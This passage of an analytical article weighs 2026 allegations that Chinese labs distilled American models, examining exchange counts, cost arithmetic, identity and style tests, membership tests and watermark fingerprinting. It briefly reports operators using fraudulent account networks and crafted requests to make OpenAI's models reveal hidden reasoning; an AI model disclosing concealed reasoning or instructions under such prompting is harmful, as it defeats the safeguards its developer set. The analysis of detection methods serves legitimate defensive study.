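The memo also reveals much less about R1 than some readers assumed. It mainly describes continuing activity, whereas DeepSeek had finished R1 by January 2025. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Just Security wrote that the memo and Anthropic's accusation made it "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If DeepSeek was distilling in 2025, it is more likely to have done so in 2024 too, but that doesn't show how much V3 or R1 gained, or how much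 of their efficiency came from engineering.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. DeepSeek competes with it by giving away models, and OpenAI used the memo to ask the government to work with industry on defences against distillation. This is a reason to want the underlying records, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

### What the training costs include

The accusation drew a lot of attention partly because DeepSeek's models seemed cheap. Windows Central argued that the low-cost claims would carry less weight if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went further and said the allegation contradicted DeepSeek's reported costs.

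The revised R1 paper breaks down the cost of R1 as follows, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used.

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Scientific American puts that cost at about $6 million, so the steps in the table added about 5%. The table also excludes the experiments that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with different chips. Data Center Dynamics reported that the $6 million seemed to cover a single training run, which would leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips.

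The $6 million figure is believable for a single training run, even without distillation. At $2 an hour, it buys about 3 million GPU-hours. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each GPU would have had to perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

Buying outputs wouldn't have added much to DeepSeek's costs either. Its 800,000 fine-tuning samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Buying that many from another company would have cost $43,000 at $10 per million tokens, or $258,000 at $60 per million. The higher figure is nearly as much as R1's entire reported cost, but only about 4% of the combined cost of V3 and R1.

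Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, its published figures could accurately record what it spent on computing. But they would understate the cost of reaching the same level without a leader to learn from, because they would leave out the cost of developing the teacher. In January 2025, many people compared the price of one run with the entire budget of an American lab, which was a mistake whether or not distillation occurred. Data Center Dynamics reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said V3 was not as cheap as people thought.

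A lab can also distill another lab's models and do good engineering of its own. Around the time Sacks accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, he said the company was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips.

### What would settle the question

DeepSeek has said that it pretrained V3 on web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models, and V3 often called itself ChatGPT. People connected with DeepSeek probably also collected outputs directly from OpenAI, although the evidence comes from OpenAI and from anonymous accounts of what Microsoft saw. Nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on those outputs, or that either model would have been much worse without them.

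OpenAI could give an independent examiner the answers it sent to the suspect accounts. V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so the examiner could measure how much probability they assign to those exact answers, compared with similar answers that OpenAI never sent to anyone. A large difference would be strong evidence that the models were trained on OpenAI's answers. Finding no difference would prove less, because a lab can rewrite a teacher's answers before training on them, or use the teacher only to grade its own model's work.

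DeepSeek could answer more directly by showing the examiner V3's fine-tuning data and records of where it came from. If some of it came from OpenAI's models, researchers could measure its effect by fine-tuning the public pretrained model again without that data and then retraining R1. Retraining R1 would cost about $300,000, by DeepSeek's figures.

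## The allegations against other labs in 2026

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

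Over the next eight months, Anthropic made a bigger accusation against Alibaba. The White House and three security agencies also made accusations, and OpenAI accused Moonshot. The accusers have published more than they did about R1, but most of it concerns who collected outputs and how many, and very little concerns how much the outputs improved anyone's model.

### What Anthropic counted

| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the lab |
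|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

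Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. This is a stronger claim than Microsoft's researchers made in 2024, when they thought only that some heavy users might be linked to DeepSeek. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish any logs that outsiders could check.

As with OpenAI's memo, knowing who sent the requests doesn't show why they sent them, because an employee who only wanted help with programming would also have needed a reseller. Anthropic says that one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Its main evidence that the purpose was distillation is that variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Ordinary work doesn't explain this pattern well, but Anthropic doesn't say what share of the 16 million exchanges fitted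 it.

The accounts would have been hard to spot individually. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which one person using a coding agent could easily reach.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If MiniMax had needed only a competent teacher, it could have kept using the old model, so it apparently thought the new one was worth switching to immediately. Anthropic also says it followed the campaign through to the launch of MiniMax's model, which put it in a good position to estimate how much that model had gained from Claude, but it published no estimate.

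On 10 June, Anthropic sent a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account each day. Anthropic called this the largest such campaign it knew of against its models. The requests targeted agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

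Anthropic used its February disclosure to defend American restrictions on chip exports. It argued that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so their progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Interconnects describes almost the opposite relationship. A lab with more money than chips can buy outputs, so the provider's chips generate the data. The lab still needs its own chips to train on that data, but distillation lets it get more out of them.

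### How much text that could be

The amount of training data depends on how long the exchanges were. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to all four labs. It compares the results with the 20 billion tokens in a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 and the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

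| Lab | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's data | Multiple of the R1 students' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.08–0.19 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 | 8.5–21 |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 | 33–81 |
| Alibaba | 288–720 billion | 14–36 | 72–180 |

By these figures, three of the labs collected more text than Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable, and that the amounts of text attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model.

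However, the totals may include a lot of repetition, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with every request. Suppose it takes 20 steps to repair a program and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000, so the average is 10,500, which is within Lambert's range. The exchanges total 210,000 tokens, but the finished transcript has only 20,000. If most of the traffic was like this, there would be about a tenth as much distinct text as the table gives. MiniMax would then have 13 to 33 billion tokens, which is still roughly as much as Olmo 3's whole dataset.

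The counts could also be too low, because they include only what Anthropic detected on Claude. Lambert says they are "just scratching the surface" of the synthetic data people generate with American companies' APIs.

Lambert judged that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on V4, the model DeepSeek was then developing. The volume alone doesn't justify calling the effect negligible. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected nearly as much text as it used to distill R1 into six ordinary models. Other researchers have taught a strong pretrained model to reason with only about a thousand examples.

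The nature of the requests gives Lambert a better argument. A grade can be a few words long, so an estimate of 10,000 tokens is probably far too high for many of these exchanges, and inoffensive answers about dissidents don't make a model more capable. DeepSeek also had its own reasoning models by then, so it didn't need Claude to teach V4 the basics. And 150,000 grades couldn't have supported much reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained a 32B model without a teacher, the model wrote 512 answers at each of more than 10,000 steps, so that many grades would have covered only about 293 steps.

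The same number of grades could do more if DeepSeek used them to train a reward model, which can then score any number of answers. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers. So Claude probably contributed little to V4's general ability, but 150,000 exchanges would be enough to help with one part of its training.

### Whether Fable 5 could have shaped Kimi K3

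Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It is an open-weight model with nearly three trillion parameters, and on several benchmarks it matched or beat the best American models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In a post on X six days later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which is Anthropic's most powerful model according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). He said that Moonshot had developed a special platform for distilling American models on a large scale, as The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported.

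Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If both of his claims are true, it is harder to tell how much distillation contributed to K3, because better chips would also have improved it.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers said there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some drew attention to K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a commercial reason to support the accusation but was more careful than Kratsios, telling Bloomberg it was "too early" to say whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs.

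Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded with a joke in a post reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

Xia's dates leave out Fable's first release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model on 9 June. The US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and AsiaOne reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide. Anthropic's *Newsroom* dates its return to 1 July. K3 therefore came out 37 days after Fable's first release, and the public had access to Fable on about 18 of those days. Moonshot could also have worked during the interruption with anything it had collected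 in June.

Fable came too late to have much influence on K3's pretraining, since Epoch AI estimates that training a model like this might take three months. Moonshot also wouldn't have had enough text. If it had collected outputs as fast as Alibaba allegedly did, it would have had 115 to 290 billion tokens after 18 days, less than 1% of the 34 trillion that Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1.

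For fine-tuning, however, collecting as much text as Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would take between one and three days at Alibaba's alleged pace. If K3 uses 60 billion of its parameters for each token, training on that text would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand GPUs, each working at the speed that V3's published cost implies, would finish in about six hours. The 60 billion figure is an assumption, but even if training took ten times as long, it would fit comfortably between 1 July and the launch.

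Fable could also have helped with the last part of K3's reinforcement learning by supplying tasks, demonstrating solutions or grading attempts. But if the run began before June, Fable came too late to help with the start.

Collecting outputs quickly is easier than making good use of them. Interconnects notes that a new teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse for reasons that take research to understand, and a lab two weeks from a launch has little time for that research. Moonshot would have had a head start if it already had a working process for training on earlier Claude models. It may also have had slightly more time than the launch date suggests. The News International reported on 22 July that K3 was expected to "go public" by 27 July. If this meant the downloadable version, Moonshot could in theory have kept training that version after the launch.

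Xia is right that nobody could build K3 from Fable's outputs in 15 days, but Moonshot could have used them to improve a nearly finished model. They would probably have helped most with specific skills, such as building web interfaces. K3 topped a leaderboard for that skill within a day of its launch. Its broad knowledge must have come from earlier training.

Moonshot had more time to use the outputs of older Claude models. Anthropic disclosed Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with them almost five months before K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used them at any point in K3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If K3 learned a lot from Claude, it probably learned more from those models than from Fable.

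### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The report describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract "protected reasoning", the working that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI says the operators used requests that got its models to reveal this reasoning, and did not break into any database or read other users' conversations.

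Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity was low on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working on Moonshot's behalf but said it was unclear whether the rest was related.

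This attribution is harder to assess than Anthropic's. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for it and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic had at least said what kinds of records it used to identify each lab.

The published numbers are also small for what Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, calls "wide-scale distillation". The 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of four each. Even at 25,000 tokens per prompt, that would yield 400 million tokens, a tenth of what the models distilled from R1 were trained on. OpenAI gave no total for the whole month, which would be larger.

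Still, the contrast between R1's students and ChatGPT's imitators suggests that a student model learns more from a reasoning trace than from an ordinary answer. If most of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, they would have produced many times the thousand or so traces that sufficed in the smallest experiments. But those experiments started with models that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, and a lab that already has a strong reasoning model has less to gain.

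The timing makes a large effect on K3 less likely. The activity peaked more than a week after Moonshot launched the model and was much lower before the launch. If Moonshot was responsible, it was probably collecting most of this data for a later model.

Chinese labs seem to have moved quickly to distilling GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September as its most powerful model to date. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described labs that wanted to extract Astra's capabilities as a growing group of OpenAI's customers, and named DeepSeek and Moonshot in connection with this. The shift resembles MiniMax's switch to the new Claude model in February. Followers that behave this way gain more from distillation when leaders release better models, and would gain less if leaders stopped releasing them. But their preference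 for the newest model doesn't show how well they would do without a leader's model to distill.

### Core strategy or one factor among several

American security agencies have made the broadest claim about how much distillation matters. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the developer of the GLM models) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development strategy.

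The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations about which models each company used. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5. StepFun allegedly used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. The agencies also say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, either alone or together with Claude Opus. They don't explain how they know any of this. They also give no amount or date for the K3 data, so that claim can't be checked against the 37 days.

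The dates in the passage on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after both. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published during 2025. That wouldn't explain why the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, well after mid-2025.

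The agencies' list also omits o1, the OpenAI model whose reasoning many people suspected DeepSeek of copying. The list may be incomplete, but it does not support that suspicion.

Some of the other alleged conduct isn't clearly unauthorised distillation. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its own software, so some of its 13 million exchanges could have been ordinary programming work. This use would break Anthropic's restrictions on access from China, but it would be distillation only if MiniMax trained a model on the results.

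The agencies support the word "core" by citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies found distillation useful, but weaker evidence that they depended on it, because outputs are cheap. At $10 per million tokens, even Alibaba's 288 to 720 billion tokens would have cost about $3 million to $7 million, and the agencies say that the companies cut their costs further by sharing subscriptions. A company as large as Alibaba could spend that much on something helpful but not essential.

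In Interconnects, Lambert comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He would not call distillation a crucial factor even in the Chinese labs' post-training, the stages after pretraining where a teacher model is most useful. He points out that these labs have published excellent work on reinforcement learning. He also says they have become good at distillation, which takes real research.

However, Lambert was writing on the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, before Alibaba's alleged total came out in June. That total is about 1.7 times the other three labs' combined total. Lambert also expected the advantage of distilling Claude's agentic skills to fade within months as other models caught up, but Alibaba's campaign, which began two months after he wrote, targeted much the same skills.

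SCSP supports strong action against distillation but is more cautious than the agencies about its effects. It treats Anthropic's numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified, acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains, and warns that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

"Core" is probably a fairer description for some companies than for others. It fits DeepSeek worst, at least for Claude, because Anthropic counted so few exchanges. It is more plausible for post-training at MiniMax or Alibaba, where Claude's outputs could have outnumbered all the other fine-tuning data. But no lab could have got most of its pretraining text this way. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, would supply at most about 2% of the tokens Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1.

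## What documents and tests of model outputs reveal about who trains on whom

The counts of exchanges with Claude and GPT all come from companies that were accusing a competitor. Two other kinds of evidence don't depend on those companies' logs. Developers sometimes disclose in papers, patents or court which models they trained on, and anyone with access to a finished model can look for traces of a teacher model in its answers.

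### What Chinese researchers have published

In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents about distillation. According to the report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the practice has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training data.

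Some researchers openly name the models whose outputs they used for training. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper co-written by researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model how to coordinate a group of AI agents.

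The Shanghai paper came out two months before R1, so Chinese researchers could evidently collect o1's answers and train on them by then. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek did the same, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek did. Two of the three projects trained only small models for particular purposes, and the third used far fewer examples than any of the campaigns Anthropic described.

The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced labs. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

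Chinese government policy encourages distillation, but the documents that Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. This policy is weak evidence of copying from abroad, because factories often need small, cheap models for narrow tasks and can distil them from larger Chinese models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

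Military research has attracted the most concern. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. In one, researchers from a military unit that may belong to China's rocket force used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in quality between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. In another, a university team working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

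AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which had similar findings. The two reviews aren't independent, because Reuters drew on Jamestown's research, verified it and added about two dozen cases, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

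Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI at the start of the article, but says at the end that its role "is not decisive". The article's examples fit "not decisive" better, since most of them concern small models or narrow tasks. Cheung notes that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers behind these examples describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. Current practice could be much more advanced. The papers also can't show how much distillation contributed to a model like Kimi K3, because the researchers who publish their methods mostly don't work on the models that compete with Claude and GPT.

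### American developers with other labs' models as teachers

American companies distil each other's models too. During the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI, which develops the Grok models, had distilled OpenAI's technology. According to Interconnects, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil each other, and when asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." This is better evidence than an accusation because Musk was testifying about his own company and had nothing obvious to gain from the admission. But the exchange doesn't show which models xAI used or how much they helped.

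Lambert says in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He says the Olmo models, which he helped build at the research institute Ai2, learned from a mix of open and closed models. He thinks most startups and research groups smaller than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

A more recent example is Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. 董's article *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, on a Chinese financial news site, cites a Financial Times report that Inkling's architecture drew on DeepSeek-V3 and that, after pretraining, its developers used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

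Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "trained from scratch". Both accounts can be true, because this phrase normally means a company did its own pretraining. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the compute of R1's pretraining. Using Kimi's outputs would have saved Thinking Machines almost none of that compute.

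Inkling may also have passed this teacher, Kimi K2.5, on at least one task. On the Design Arena leaderboard, where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1257 and Kimi K2.5 scored 1185. Inkling hadn't passed the frontier, since Claude Fable 5 scored 1329, and Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling isn't the strongest model available.

China's commerce ministry has used such cases to accuse Washington of double standards. In July 2026, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it didn't name any. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Building on these models counts as distillation only if the developers also train on the models' outputs.

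These examples show that who trains on whom doesn't depend only on nationality. They don't show leaders learning from followers, because Nvidia, Ai2 and Thinking Machines were all behind the frontier when they trained on other companies' models. They used Chinese models at least partly because Chinese labs publish strong ones that anyone can download.

### Asking a model who it is

When a developer hasn't disclosed its teachers, the simplest test is to ask the model what it is. DeepSeek-V3 came under suspicion when it called itself ChatGPT. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made this test systematic. They started with 25 questions about a model's developers, and their translations, and used a program to search for rewordings that made a model contradict its official identity.

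DeepSeek-V3 claimed a false identity, such as GPT or Claude, in 25% of attempts, but some of the reworded questions named other models, which could have suggested the answer. When Lee and colleagues counted only answers that named a model the question had not mentioned, the figure fell to 7%.

Another AI model judged the answers. People checked samples from four of the tested models and agreed with at least 96% of the judge's findings of false identity. The judge was therefore good at recognising false claims, but this doesn't show how often a false claim means that a developer distilled another model, which is the error rate that matters.

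The test can miss distillation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, but its outputs usually listed Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. They think Microsoft had deliberately cleaned up the training data about the model's identity.

The test can also give false alarms, because a base model (one that has only been pretrained) can pick up a false identity from the web. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29% of attempts, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning reduced this to 8%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the rate from 21% to 0.1%. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates as a sign that base models are more distilled. But the results fit a simpler explanation, that nobody had yet trained those models to give their own names.

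Their most suspicious result concerns Qwen-Max, a closed Alibaba model from September 2024. It also claimed a false identity in 25% of attempts, and about a third of those answers referred to Claude, whereas Alibaba's open models mostly referred to GPT. Under pressure, Qwen-Max would refuse to play a role and then introduce itself as Claude, in words very similar to Claude's own refusals. Web text is a less convincing explanation here, because it would have to affect this model differently from Alibaba's others. Lee and colleagues published this result more than a year before Anthropic accused Alibaba, so it is independent of the accusation, but it is also much older than the 2026 campaign that Anthropic described.

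### Comparing how models write

A student may also pick up its teacher's writing habits. One way to look for these is to count the pairs of neighbouring words that two models' answers share. The phrase "it is important to note" contains four such pairs, so two models that overuse it will score higher. This method misses similarities that don't involve the same words, so Lee and colleagues also had an AI judge rate how similar the answers were in style, logic and content, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar).

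The table compares several models with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | Judge's similarity score | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.14 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

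The two measures disagree about DeepSeek-V3. The judge rated it closer to GPT-4o than Phi-4 was, although Phi-4 is a known student of GPT models. By shared word pairs, Phi-4 is the closest to GPT-4o, ahead of even the other version of GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3 is only slightly closer than Llama. One known student isn't enough to show which measure is better, but the disagreement makes it hard to rely on either to tell how much a model was distilled.

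Models can also give similar answers because they are correct, since two capable models solving the same equation will often take the same steps. On mathematics problems, the judge gave Gemini 4.31, the same as the older GPT-4o, although Lee and colleagues count Gemini among the models with little sign of distillation.

This problem is even clearer with reasoning models. When Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity on mathematics problems, as high as OpenAI's own o1-mini and higher than the full o1. They also compared R1 with six smaller models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from it, and those scored only 3.24 to 3.78. R1's high score is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek copied o1, because the test can't reliably tell a distilled model from an unrelated model that is good at the same problems.

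Lee and colleagues tried to validate the judge by fine-tuning a 7B Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one set of questions, the model's similarity score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so the score does respond to imitation. But they tested the model on the same data it had trained on, which is an easier case than finding a teacher's influence on new questions.

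### Testing for particular texts

An independent examiner could use a membership test to check whether DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to texts it may have trained on with those it gives to similar texts it can't have seen.

Testing whether a model was trained on a single text rarely works. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most methods did little better than chance on language models' pretraining data. A model trained on trillions of tokens may retain almost nothing specific about one page. Checking whether it can reproduce the text isn't reliable either, because models fail to reproduce many texts they were trained on and sometimes complete texts that weren't in their training data.

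However, a company with logs of what it sent to a suspect account can test many texts together. Suppose that for each prompt, an examiner has one answer the company sent to the account and one it never sent to anybody. If the test identifies the sent answer 51% of the time, it is useless for a single pair. But over 100,000 independent pairs, it would be right about 51,000 times, and random guessing would do that well less than once in a billion attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, so the volume could be large enough. The signal may also be stronger in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because labs often train on fine-tuning data several times.

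### Fingerprints planted in a teacher's answers

A company can make its outputs easier to recognise by adding a statistical watermark. In an established method, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red". The teacher model then chooses green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on the text learns some of the same preference.

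To test a suspect model, the company measures how often it chooses green tokens. A model that never learned from the fingerprinted text should choose them about half the time. If the model chooses them with average frequency g across n different contexts, the probability that an innocent model would do so by chance is at most

p = exp(−2n·(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts and a green frequency of 52%, p is about 0.0003. At 50.5%, p is 0.61, which is no evidence, and the company would need 160,000 contexts to be as confident as at 52%.

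A stronger preference for green tokens is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues try to limit this loss of quality by using a small stand-in for the student to find green tokens to which the student would already assign a high probability, and mainly favouring those. They adapted the technique from a defence meant to make distilled students worse.

They tested it with a 7B teacher and 3B students on school mathematics problems, running 100 trials with fingerprinted answers and 100 with ordinary ones. In the most realistic setting, the company could see only the student's text and had used a different kind of model as the stand-in. The new method detected 55% of the students trained on fingerprinted answers, compared with 24% for the older method. Neither method flagged any of the 100 students trained on ordinary answers, but with only 100 trials, the true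 false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

At these settings the teacher solved about two-thirds of the problems with either method, compared with about 80% with a weaker fingerprint. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers, so Xu and colleagues expect them to fingerprint only their answers to suspicious requests. The student would then train on a mixture of text with and without the fingerprint, which made detection harder in their experiments. Detection was much easier when they tested the student on the exact text it had trained on. A company that keeps records of its answers could come close to running that test.

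The researchers tested the student models immediately after fine-tuning. A follower lab would usually continue with reinforcement learning, which might weaken the signal. Fingerprints also can't settle disputes over past distillation unless the teacher's owner was already using them at the time. Xu and colleagues write that companies that suspect distillation currently have no statistically grounded way to prove it.

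In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "watermarks" of American models had turned up in many Chinese models, according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft* reports that he named no companies and gave no technical evidence. If he meant fingerprints planted by American labs, they could be the strongest evidence yet that Chinese labs trained on American outputs. He could also have meant models' habitual phrases or false claims about their identity, which are much weaker evidence. Cheung says that Lee and colleagues' results corroborate Bessent's claim, but Lee and colleagues didn't test for watermarks.

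### From a trace to its source and its value

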